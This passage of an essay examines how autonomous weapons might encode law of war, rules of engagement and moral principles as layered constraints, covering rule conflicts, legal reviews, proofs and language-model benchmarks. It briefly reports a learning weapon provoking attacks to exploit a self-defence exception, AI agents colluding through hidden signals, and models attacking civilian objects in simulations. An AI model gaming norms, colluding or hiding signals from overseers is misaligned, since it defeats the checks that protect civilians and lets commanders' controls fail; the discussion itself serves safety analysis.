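| 200 metres | Same condition | Allows | The legal layer, through the assessment | Forbidden by the legal layer |
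| 0 metres | Same condition | Allows | The legal layer, through the assessment | Forbidden by the legal layer |

With the zone set at 500 metres, brigade's order forbids the strike even if it would be lawful. The commander can shrink the zone to 200 metres, but this lifts only his own restriction. Someone must still compare the expected harm to civilians with the advantage of destroying the tank, and consider whether waiting for the tank to move would be safer. If nobody has done so, the legal layer blocks the strike.

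If brigade reduces the radius from 200 metres to zero, the change makes no difference to this tank, though it would to one at 150 metres. The hospital's protection does not depend on the radius, but the hospital could lose it through the conduct of people there, under the conditions in Article 13.

### When holding fire is a breach

An intersection can only remove acts. A weapon that did nothing would pass every test based on prohibitions, but the law sometimes requires people to act. Article 57 requires them to cancel certain attacks. Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to prevent and deal with breaches by the people under their command, and the Third Geneva Convention requires a state to protect its prisoners of war from violence.

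Suppose a missile-defence gun guards an ammunition depot next to a prison camp, and rockets are heading for the camp. The rules of engagement (ROE) card authorises the gun to defend only the depot. If the ROE layer blocks it from firing, prisoners whom the state has a duty to protect may die.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) contains a milder example in a simulated search and rescue task. One agent avoids hazards by replacing its next action whenever another would lead to a preferable state. Unlike some of the other agents, it does not look for victims beyond those its task requires. A moral layer made up only of prohibitions would have the same limitation.

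An engineer can represent a duty to act by including "hold fire" and "carry on" in *A* and letting a layer prohibit them. The legal layer could then prohibit the gun from doing nothing while rockets approach the prisoners. However, if the ROE layer also prohibits it from firing, *P* is empty.

The problem is worse for a missile already in flight. Suppose a school bus pulls up beside the target ten seconds before impact. The missile can still turn towards an orchard, where it has an even chance of killing a farm worker, or towards an empty field outside Area North, where the card forbids any missile to land.

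| Where the missile lands | Expected civilian deaths | Inside Area North? |
|---|---|---|
| The original target | 20 | Yes |
| The orchard | 0.5 | Yes |
| The field | 0 | No |

The legal layer allows only the field, because it would cause less harm than the orchard. The ROE layer allows only the other two options, so no option satisfies both layers. The missile is already in flight and cannot wait for instructions.

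*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes the same difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to follow duty, safety, moral and social norms. The basic method selects the plan most likely to satisfy every norm. If the norms can't all be satisfied, every plan has zero probability of success, so a plan with a minor lapse scores the same as a disastrous one. The paper therefore gives each norm a weight.

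Using weights for the missile would bring back the problem with a merged score. If each expected death adds 10 penalty points and leaving Area North adds 6, the orchard gets 5 points and the field gets 6. The missile would turn towards the farm worker to avoid crossing a line on brigade's map.

### Finding conflicts before launch

Staff can find many conflicts by comparing rules before a mission. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) classifies conflicts by how the acts they govern are related. Two norms may govern the same act, as when one order requires the unit to destroy a bridge and another forbids it. One act may be a special case of the other, as when the unit must attack convoys but must not attack those carrying prisoners. Or the acts may only partly overlap, as when the unit must attack tanks but must not fire near the bridge, and a tank parks beside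 it.

Some methods then change the norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) presents a way to decide which norms to keep, modify or remove. A commander could let software modify or remove lines on his own rules-of-engagement card, but he has no power to let it remove a treaty rule.

Another common method lets a permission override a prohibition, as *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) does when both concern the same action. This makes sense if the permission is an exception to that prohibition. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of letting a car cross a solid line, with caution, to get past a stalled vehicle. But if a permission could override prohibitions in other layers, "you may engage military vehicles" would override the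 ban on attacking prisoners when they are inside such a vehicle. An exception should therefore stay in the same layer as the rule it limits.

### Ordered rulebooks

The best-developed way of ranking norms comes from work on self-driving cars. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at the car company nuTonomy. A rule is a function *r* that gives each outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

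Outcome *x* counts as at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If the rule against killing civilians ranks above the Area North boundary rule, the field is better than the orchard, because it violates the boundary rule more but the higher-ranked rule less. Making the boundary rule more important can't change that result unless somebody changes the ranking.

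*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) relates this to other methods. A weighted score gives every rule the same rank, which is what the engineers did when their software chose to kill a wounded artillery commander. A complete ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Two rules can also be incomparable, meaning nobody has ranked one above the other or declared them equal. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses the same basic definitions.

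A complete ranking can be too rigid. If a second field inside Area North carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the missile would fly to the field outside the area, even if brigade had an excellent reason for the boundary. An engineer could treat very small differences in risk as ties, but somebody would have to set the threshold.

Censi and colleagues also show that the ranking of rules can change what a car does when it cannot avoid a collision. They fed the car's planning software false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres away and were moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With one rule for all collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that were the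 car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the collision would be faster.

That result might suit a liability lawyer but not the passengers. An army could similarly treat strikes it would be blamed for as worse than strikes that kill more people. Censi and colleagues argue that the important priorities on safety and liability should be set in national and global regulations after public discussion, not by engineers. For a weapon, the ministry should approve the ranking and publish as much of it as possible.

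Rulebooks also do not classify any option as unacceptable, because a car about to crash must still choose the least bad outcome. This is less suitable for a weapon that has not fired. If the weapon used a rulebook to choose from a list of only strikes, it would always select one, however unlawful. A safer design would use the intersection before launch, with holding fire as an option, and use a rulebook only when every available act breaks a rule.

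Grouping makes a large set of rules easier to rank. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200. Ranking 200 rules against one another involves 19,900 pairs, but ranking a dozen groups involves only 66. In *ScenicRules* (2026), each group works as a small rulebook, and priorities can change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress ahead of road rules and drive against the traffic. A weapon's card could similarly change its own priorities in an emergency, but it should not be able to reorder the legal layer.

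Adding a rule also affects the two methods differently. Censi and colleagues found that adding a rule to a rulebook is sure to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if the new rule ranks below all the others. In an intersection, a new prohibition can only remove options, wherever the engineer puts it, and this is safe as long as a lawful option remains.

### Should the law always come first?

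Liao and colleagues reject a fixed rule that ranks the law above a machine's other stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law requires the house to alert the police, the parents want to handle the matter themselves, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The software builds arguments from these norms, finds consistent sets of arguments, and compares the values behind them.

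When legality is ranked highest, one method of comparing the values selects calling the police, while another leaves calling and not calling tied. The facts, norms and ranking of values are the same in both cases, so the answer depends on the comparison method, a technical choice that the family would probably never notice.

An autonomous weapon can't treat the ban on shooting prisoners as one stakeholder's opinion, because neither the commander nor the manufacturer may waive it. The law should therefore override the rules of engagement and the moral layer, but only when it forbids or requires an act. If the law merely permits a strike, either of the other two layers should still be able to block it. Otherwise every lawful strike would go ahead, and those layers would have no effect.

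This resolves the missile case, since the law requires the safer choice and the boundary is only an order. It does not help when two legal duties conflict, or when the card requires an act that the moral layer forbids and holding fire would also lead to deaths. For those cases, an army has to rank the rules before launch or refer the decision to a person.

### Duties after a breach

Even a good ranking cannot prevent every mistake, and some duties begin only after a mistake. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, if the weapon may have hit a medical unit, it must stop firing, send the location to its headquarters and preserve its records.

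These rules also need an order of priority. If the card orders radio silence, an ROE layer that works as an ordinary filter will block the message about the clinic, and the patients may wait hours for help. The Geneva Conventions require the parties to take all possible measures to search for the wounded and sick. The commander should therefore decide before launch when the weapon must break radio silence, because it may not be able to ask him afterwards.

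Despite its name, the "deontic repair rule" in *Moral Rebel Agents* changes the agent's plan before the agent takes a worse action. It compares only the immediate results of the possible next actions, so a weapon using it could still fly into a position from which every later option is bad.

### When to ask a person

Before launch, referral to a person is usually better than a fixed ranking, because the weapon can hold fire while it waits. Referral also makes sense when nobody has ranked two conflicting rules. The software uses the source label to choose between contacting the officer who can lift the block and contacting a legal adviser.

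The gun beside the prison camp might have thirty seconds, which may be enough for an officer who is already watching to decide. The missile has ten seconds, so it needs a ranking that people approved in advance. If no answer comes, the weapon should hold fire unless someone has already decided that holding fire would be the worse breach in these circumstances.

### Shared mistakes

Three layers that rely on the same classifier are not independent safeguards. If their mistakes were unrelated and each layer missed one unlawful strike in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But if the classifier mistakes a hospital for a barracks, all three layers receive the label "barracks" and may allow the strike. Adding a fourth layer that used the same classifier would not help, because it would receive the same wrong label.

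*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that layered safeguards are weaker when the layers tend to fail together, and proposes using different mechanisms, models and organisations. It cites findings that language models tend to rate their own outputs more favourably and that AI agents can collude through hidden signals. For a weapon, the best solution is to give the layers different evidence. The legal layer could check the target's coordinates against a no-strike list, while an operator looks at the image without first seeing the classifier's label. This helps only if the sources are independent. A new field hospital may be missing from the list and invisible to the operator, in which case the layered design would not protect it.

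Separate layers also block more proper strikes. If each of the three wrongly blocks 5% of them, and the errors are again independent, together they will block about 14%. That may be acceptable on an empty road, but not when holding fire lets rockets keep falling on prisoners.

### Rules with two sources

An engineer should store a rule with two sources, such as the ban on attacking mosques, in both layers. The main risk is that someone updates a mosque's position in one layer but not the other. Keeping the positions in a shared map avoids this, but an error in the map then affects every layer.

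If lawyers disagree about whether a rule is law, putting it only in the ROE layer would let a commander lift a rule that may bind him. It is safer to put it in the legal layer and use a label to explain the dispute and state that the army applies the rule without accepting that the law requires it. The commander loses some flexibility if the rule turns out to be only policy.

### Weapons that learn to create exceptions

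A weapon that learns from rewards may find ways around all three layers. Suppose its training rewards successful strikes, and the card's limits do not apply in self-defence. The weapon could learn to fly close to enemy soldiers until they shoot at it, then fire back under the exception. Each layer would check the return fire, but none would check the approach that provoked the soldiers.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of problem norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designer wanted. The test settings in his thesis distinguish norms that the agent itself defeats from those that something else defeats. An engineer could use the same distinction to deny the weapon any exception its own conduct caused. That works for simple cases, but it can be hard to tell whether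 a drone flew low to provoke an attack or to identify a target.

Training can also discourage breaches before the layers have to stop them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to decide when to punish a learning agent for violating a norm. The method treats avoiding violations and completing the task as separate objectives, and Neufeld reports that it works whatever the size of the punishment. An army would still need the layers, because trained behaviour can fail in situations the training did not include.

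### Who speaks for morality?

Since no authority issues moral principles, an army has to decide who writes the moral layer. If an engineer writes it, he could block lawful orders because of his private opinions, which the army doesn't allow its own soldiers to do. If the ministry writes it, the layer becomes another form of policy.

The best reply is to accept that the moral principles are policy and make a named official answer for each one. That official should adopt the principle, give reasons for it and state who may lift it. In the truck case, the brigade commander could then allow the strike over the moral objection, but would have to explain why the six deaths were necessary. The label should read "moral principle adopted by the ministry", so that nobody mistakes the ministry's decision for proof that the principle is correct.

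Finding an independent standard is difficult even for researchers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* assesses legal and moral risk separately when it tests language models, but takes its casualty threshold from the military. An outside ethics panel could propose stricter principles and publish its objections if the ministry rejected them, but it could not make the ministry adopt them. There is no good reply to the complaint that the government most tempted to weaken the moral layer also controls it.

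## Reviewing, testing and recording

A layered design does not correct mistakes in the legal layer. States can look for these mistakes through legal review and testing before they field a weapon, and after a strike through investigations that depend on what the weapon recorded.

### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 article that could identify fewer than 20 countries with such reviews. The United States and Israel review new weapons although they have not joined the protocol, and the United States describes its reviews as policy.

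The protocol does not say who must carry out the review. A committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser may do it, if they know the law and understand the technology. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review complex AI. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on one by the seller or another government.

The review also covers equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself, because such equipment counts as a "means of warfare". Buchan puts Israel's Lavender system in this category because it marks suspected fighters as possible targets for human analysts to check. American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, so software that proposes targets but runs on a separate computer might not be reviewed unless the lawyers treat it as an integral part of the weapon.

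Article 36 does not require an ethical or policy review, so a weapon could pass even if its ROE layer applies every ROE card wrongly and nobody has examined its moral layer. Many states add a policy check, in which case the review report should give the legal and policy results separately. A minister who reads only "not approved" cannot tell whether the obstacle is the law, which he cannot change, or a policy, which he can, just as an investigator who reads only "strike blocked" cannot tell which layer blocked it.

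### When software applies the targeting rules

Reviewers of a rifle ask whether a treaty bans it and whether its bullets cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. They do not normally ask about distinction, proportionality or precautions in particular attacks, because the soldier who fires the rifle has to apply those rules. An article in the ILA Reporter calls this approach too narrow for autonomous weapons, whose algorithms must themselves operate within the state's legal obligations.

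Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force, writing in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), proposes an additional "functional review" of the software. It examines each function that the targeting rules govern. For the function of telling army trucks from ambulances in the valley, reviewers might proceed like this:

1. Identify the rules, here distinction and the protection of medical transport.
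2. Decide what standard of performance would comply with them.
3. Describe where the weapon will perform the function, including the terrain, weather and tactical situation.
4. Obtain test data for those conditions, using realistic scenarios.
5. Assess the legal risk, then decide how much human control the weapon needs and who is responsible for what.
6. Note any behaviour that the engineers cannot predict or explain.

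The second step is the hardest, because IHL sets no permitted error rate for ambulances. The reviewers have to choose a figure and defend it, and they should state in the report that it is their judgement.

Engineers may also be unable to explain why a neural network distinguishes civilians from combatants so well in tests. Buchan warns that its record in that case "may be more luck than judgement". Reviewers could then limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

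Such a review may find that a weapon is lawful only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines a vehicle with a machine gun that identifies people accurately when it drives slowly over even ground in good weather, but much less accurately at speed in the rain. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of conditions, which the army could build into the ROE.

Putting the review's conditions on the ROE card is convenient for soldiers, who then have one card to read, but it can lead engineers to encode those conditions as ordinary ROE. If "slow speed and clear weather only" enters the software that way, the officer who issued the card can delete it, although the weapon may be unable to comply with the law without it. The condition belongs in the legal layer, with a label that names the review, and the card can repeat it.

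Copeland would also extend reviews over the weapon's whole life, from advising its designers to monitoring it after it enters service. In 2024 he wrote that Australia would try out the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months. It is unclear whether Australia has published any results.

### When an update needs a new review

Buchan thinks a weapon becomes "new" again only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it attacks the enemy's networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not count. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Australia and others, that the duty to review a weapon continues throughout its life.

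The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because an army has to keep testing a weapon to find out whether a change is material. For example, retraining could raise a classifier's overall accuracy from 95% to 97% but make the weapon far more dangerous to patients, because the classifier now fails to recognise ten ambulances in a hundred instead of one.

Compressing a model can be just as serious, although it resembles Buchan's lighter drone. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models battlefield scenarios and asked for a course of action. They ran three small models on a laptop, storing each of the models' internal numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits; using fewer bits saves memory. The table shows how often each model's recommendation complied with a legal constraint when one applied.

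| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

None of these models was fit to advise on targeting even before compression. But if an engineer compressed a better model to fit it into a drone, and recorded the change as routine, the model might lose much of the behaviour that the reviewers had approved.

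Applying Buchan's test to a weapon like the one in the valley might give these answers:

| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| Brigade moves the no-fire zone | No, if the card stays within the conditions of the last review |
| Engineers retrain or compress the classifier | Test it again on each protected class, and review it if the results differ materially |
| The army moves the weapon from open country to a town | Yes, unless the first review covered towns |
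| The weapon starts to learn during missions | Yes, and the reviewers may well refuse |
| The state joins a treaty that restricts the weapon | Yes, because the law that binds the state has changed |

Someone also has to notice the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the exact model state that the lawyers reviewed and comparing the fielded model with it at set checks. The comparison would detect an altered model but would not show whether the alteration mattered. It would also not detect the move to a town, because that does not change the software.

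### What a formal proof establishes

Testing covers a sample of situations, whereas formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model. Model checking, one common method, uses a tool to search all the states a program can reach for one that violates a stated property. If a decision depends on ten true-or-false facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to check, and with thirty facts there are more than a billion. Researchers therefore keep the part they verify small and separate from the rest of the machine.

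In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used model checking to verify a program's ethical choices. They wrote the decision-making part as a BDI agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and gave it a ranking of ethical principles. In one example, an unmanned civilian aircraft faced an emergency in which no plan satisfied every principle. They proved that the program would choose a plan that broke a principle only if no alternative was better under the ranking. The model checker examined the program itself, but used arbitrary combinations of beliefs in place of the outside world.

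In 2019 Paul Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield applied the method to physical robots. A simulator predicted the outcome of each action open to the robot, and a BDI program chose among them using rules based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The researchers verified the program's reasoning, but this does not show that the simulator's predictions were right. Rafael Cardoso and colleagues later implemented ethical governors as BDI agents, so they are suited to the same kind of proof, although none of these systems was a weapon.

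For a weapon, an engineer might prove that

always (B(*h*) → not-*attack*),

where *h* means that a man is hors de combat and B(*h*) means that the program believes he is. The proof would be worth having, because it rules out any sequence of orders and faults in the modelled logic that ends with the weapon attacking a man it has recognised as wounded. It does not protect a wounded man whom the weapon has not recognised. For that the engineer would also need *h* → B(*h*), which is a claim about cameras, smoke and darkness, and no analysis of the control logic can establish it.

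A proof also depends on the property someone chose to check. Suppose a programmer encodes Article 13 but omits the warning requirement, then proves that the weapon never attacks a clinic unless people there have committed a harmful act. The proof is valid, but the weapon may still attack a clinic that nobody warned. The proof compares the code with the programmer's reading of the law, so it cannot reveal an error in that reading.

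The method is more useful if lawyers write the properties without seeing the code. They would probably write that the weapon must not attack a clinic unless its staff have ignored a warning, and the tool would produce a sequence of events that violates this property. A lawyer can read such a sequence without knowing how to program.

Even a correct and predictable program can serve an unlawful plan. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kate Conroy (2024), who wrote earlier work on command under the name Devitt, argues that in some of the most shocking recent cases of AI-enabled harm to civilians, people had planned the harm and the software did exactly what they asked.

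### Measuring ethical difficulty

In 2024 DARPA launched a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is to handle it. For example, a system might be ready to patrol an empty sea lane but not a refugee route. DARPA has said that the programme will not build weapons.

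The participants include Lockheed Martin, Kitware, the University of New South Wales and CoVar, an American machine-learning company. CoVar plans to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and use it to calculate an ethical difficulty rating.

A difficulty rating could help an army decide what to examine more closely, for instance by showing that a system had passed only easy cases. But somebody must decide how much a nearby school adds to the rating compared with an uncertain identification, which is again the problem of choosing weights. DARPA also bases the benchmarks on the Pentagon's own principles for AI, which call for it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and a system could meet all five and still kill the six men in the truck.

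It is unclear whether any team in the programme published benchmark results in 2025 or 2026. Without published results, the programme shows that the Pentagon wants such a measure, but not that one works.

### Language models and the law of war

An engineer could try to avoid most of the encoding by giving a language model the treaty and the ROE card and asking it to apply them. Few published experiments are relevant to this approach, and the two most detailed ones tested whether models already knew the law and used it, without supplying the rules.

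*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on three American sources: the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4% across the question categories, and the worst, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. The models did better at picking out facts in a scenario than at resolving ambiguity or applying proportionality.

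Those scores are high partly because many of the questions only require a model to recognise a rule. One describes a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage, and the correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. Choosing that option does not require working out whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families also drafted the questions that models from the same families later answered, although people checked every question against its source.

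Johns and colleagues recorded the source of each question, which would allow separate scores for law and ROE, but they published scores by topic instead. Their third source, the Joint Ethics Regulation, would not provide a moral score because it covers the professional conduct of officials. One sample question concerns a senior officer's financial disclosure form.

Li and colleagues set a harder task, with 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law on 92.0% of the occasions when a constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro on 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.0%. The three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Most violations came after a model failed to identify that a legal constraint applied.

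A score of 92% is poor for a weapon. If ten legal constraints applied to a mission and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Later models may do better, but an army would need a score much closer to 100%.

The exact figures are also open to doubt, partly because the judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were among the models tested. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, but the checklists turned proportionality into fixed items even though experts disagree widely about where the limit lies. The researchers replaced the names of countries, yet all the closed models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict and none refused those set in post-Soviet Eurasia. This suggests the models could still recognise some of the wars, and they may have drawn on lawyers' judgments of them in their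 training data.

A model can also answer questions about the law correctly and still break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of forces in 90 multi-turn crisis simulations. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. GPT-4o did so despite having tied for first on the multiple-choice questions, though the two studies used different measures.

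There is therefore little evidence on the design that engineers would most want to test. To test it, experimenters would give a model a card and the text of the relevant articles, then give the same model a new version of the card, and require it to identify which source forbade each strike. A model that stopped protecting a hospital when the experimenters deleted the card's line about hospitals would fail, however high its average score.

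### Records that an investigator can use

Suppose the weapon destroys an ambulance 470 metres from the bridge, despite an order not to strike within 500 metres of it. The log shows that the classifier labelled the ambulance "army truck, 0.91" and the positioning system placed it 530 metres from the bridge, so the legal and ROE layers both allowed the strike. Investigators can trace the attack on the ambulance to the classifier and the breach of the order to the positioning system.

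The table sets out what a decision record should hold for each kind of norm.

| | Breach of law | Breach of orders | Moral failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts used | Images, label and confidence; the no-strike list | Position, time and direction of travel | Who was visible, and whether waiting was possible |
| Rule applied | Its version, and the lawyer who approved the encoding | The card's version, its issuer and when the weapon received it | The principle, and the official who adopted it |
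| Human judgement | The proportionality assessment, its author and its expiry | The approval for this target | The reason for lifting a moral objection |
| Outcome | The legal layer's verdict | The ROE layer's verdict | The moral layer's verdict |

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording a named officer, the version of the instructions and a digest of the input with each verdict and approval. A digest is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. It can prove that an image is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the image from it. The paper makes fuller "black box" recording optional, but it should be compulsory for a weapon, because an investigator who wants to know whether two men had their hands up needs to see the image.

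The record may also be destroyed when the munition explodes, if the memory is inside it. A weapon with a working link can send its record before impact, but one that has lost contact cannot, so there may be least evidence about the missions with the least human control. An army could require the weapon to drop a recorder or store a copy on another aircraft, or it could accept the loss of the record and launch fewer such missions. Strikes that the weapon blocked also need records, because holding fire can breach a duty to protect prisoners.

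Some of the most important evidence will be outside the weapon's log. If the commander had read in a test report that morning that dust makes the classifier confuse ambulances with trucks, his decision to launch may interest a prosecutor more than anything the weapon recorded. The army should therefore keep the legal review, the test results and the commander's briefing with the log. These records can preserve the reasons people gave at the time, before they had a motive to make them sound better, though no record can settle whether a strike was morally wrong.

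### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor has a companion program that deals with the people who launch the weapon. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" that takes an operator through five steps:

1. It checks that he is authorised and when he last trained.
2. He selects a mission that a superior has already approved.
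3. It shows him the mission's obligations to use force in plain language, one at a time with related cases, and he must accept each.
4. It shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training, and he accepts those too.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The design partly reflects the difference between law and orders. Operators learn the lasting legal prohibitions in training, and the advisor presents the specific obligations for each new mission. Arkin and colleagues also hold the people who write the ROE and those who translate rules into code responsible for their work.

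Their one reported experiment was a feasibility test in which an experimenter played an untrained user. The first scenario was the cemetery case from the governor's simulation, and the program displayed both the obligation to attack and the ban on attacking near cultural property. The second came from a video in which a helicopter crew shot three men who were laying a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the relevant duties towards prisoners. The test showed that the program displayed the right text, but not that a tired lieutenant would read it or act on it.

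Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can, if they knowingly accept responsibility and can inspect the rules. Their reply depends on explicit rules and a ban on learning during a mission. It is weaker for a weapon whose classifier is a neural network, because the operator can read every constraint, type his name to accept responsibility, and still not know which trucks the classifier will misclassify as tanks.

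The advisor also manages overrides. The published design has a permission to fire, *G*, which the governor sets, and an override, *V*, which the operator sets. The final permission is *G* XOR *V*, meaning that it is true when exactly one of them is true:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Can fire |
| Fire | No override | Can fire |
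| Fire | Override | Cannot fire |

The same control can therefore stop a strike or authorise one, depending on the governor's decision. Suppose an operator sees a bus and presses "override" to stop a strike just after the governor has independently withdrawn permission. Under the formula alone, the operator has now authorised the strike. The other safeguards should prevent this, since firing against the governor's decision requires coded messages from two people, while one person can stop the weapon at once. It would still be safer to add a separate "hold" control, *H*, that could never release a weapon. The permission would then be computed as (*G* or *V*) and not-*H*, where *V* serves only to authorise a strike.

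Before overriding the system to permit force, the operator must read and tick off each constraint he would violate. The program then notifies higher authorities, and if the override violates the laws of war, it would also notify military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues base this power to override on Walzer's view that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe may have to break the rules and bear the guilt. But they do not generally recommend the power, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out so that the system can err only by not firing.

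Leaving it out is better for legal bans, since no commander may lift them. The two-key rule also offers limited protection if the second key belongs to the operator's immediate superior, who probably wants the same target destroyed. A legal adviser would be more independent.

### A test plan

Conroy wants test scenarios to include the factors that matter under IHL. The July 2026 United Nations draft called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and the ICRC urged states to keep that provision. Neither Conroy nor the ICRC specifies what counts as a pass, and the pass criterion should differ for each kind of norm.

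| | Law | ROE | Moral principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases | Lawyers who have not seen the code | Officers who issue ROE cards | The official who adopted the principle, and an outside panel |
| Typical cases | Surrender, wounds, clinics with and without a warning | Targets 499, 500 and 501 metres from the bridge; expired approvals; two versions of a card | The truck before the ceasefire; soldiers racing back to seize a hilltop |
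| Pass | No violation in clear cases, and referral to a person or no strike in disputed ones | Exactly the result the card gives, in every case | The official accepts every result, and the report records the panel's objections |
| After a failure | No deployment in that setting until engineers correct the fault and lawyers review it | Correct the encoding or ask the issuer to reword the card | Revise the principle or its encoding |

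If a weapon makes no legal errors in *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They need about 300 faultless trials to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so 3,000 trials in sunshine give little evidence of how the weapon will perform in fog.

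A pass in the moral column establishes only that the weapon follows the principle the ministry adopted.

Some tests should involve all three layers. Testers can load hundreds of altered ROE cards and check that the legal layer's verdicts never change. They can deliberately label a hospital as a "barracks" to see whether the no-strike list catches the error. They can also ask real operators, under time pressure, who has the authority to lift each block shown on the screen. For missile defence, they must check that the gun fires when it should.

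The ministry should not average the columns. A weapon that applies the card perfectly in 3,000 cases and shoots one surrendering soldier has failed.
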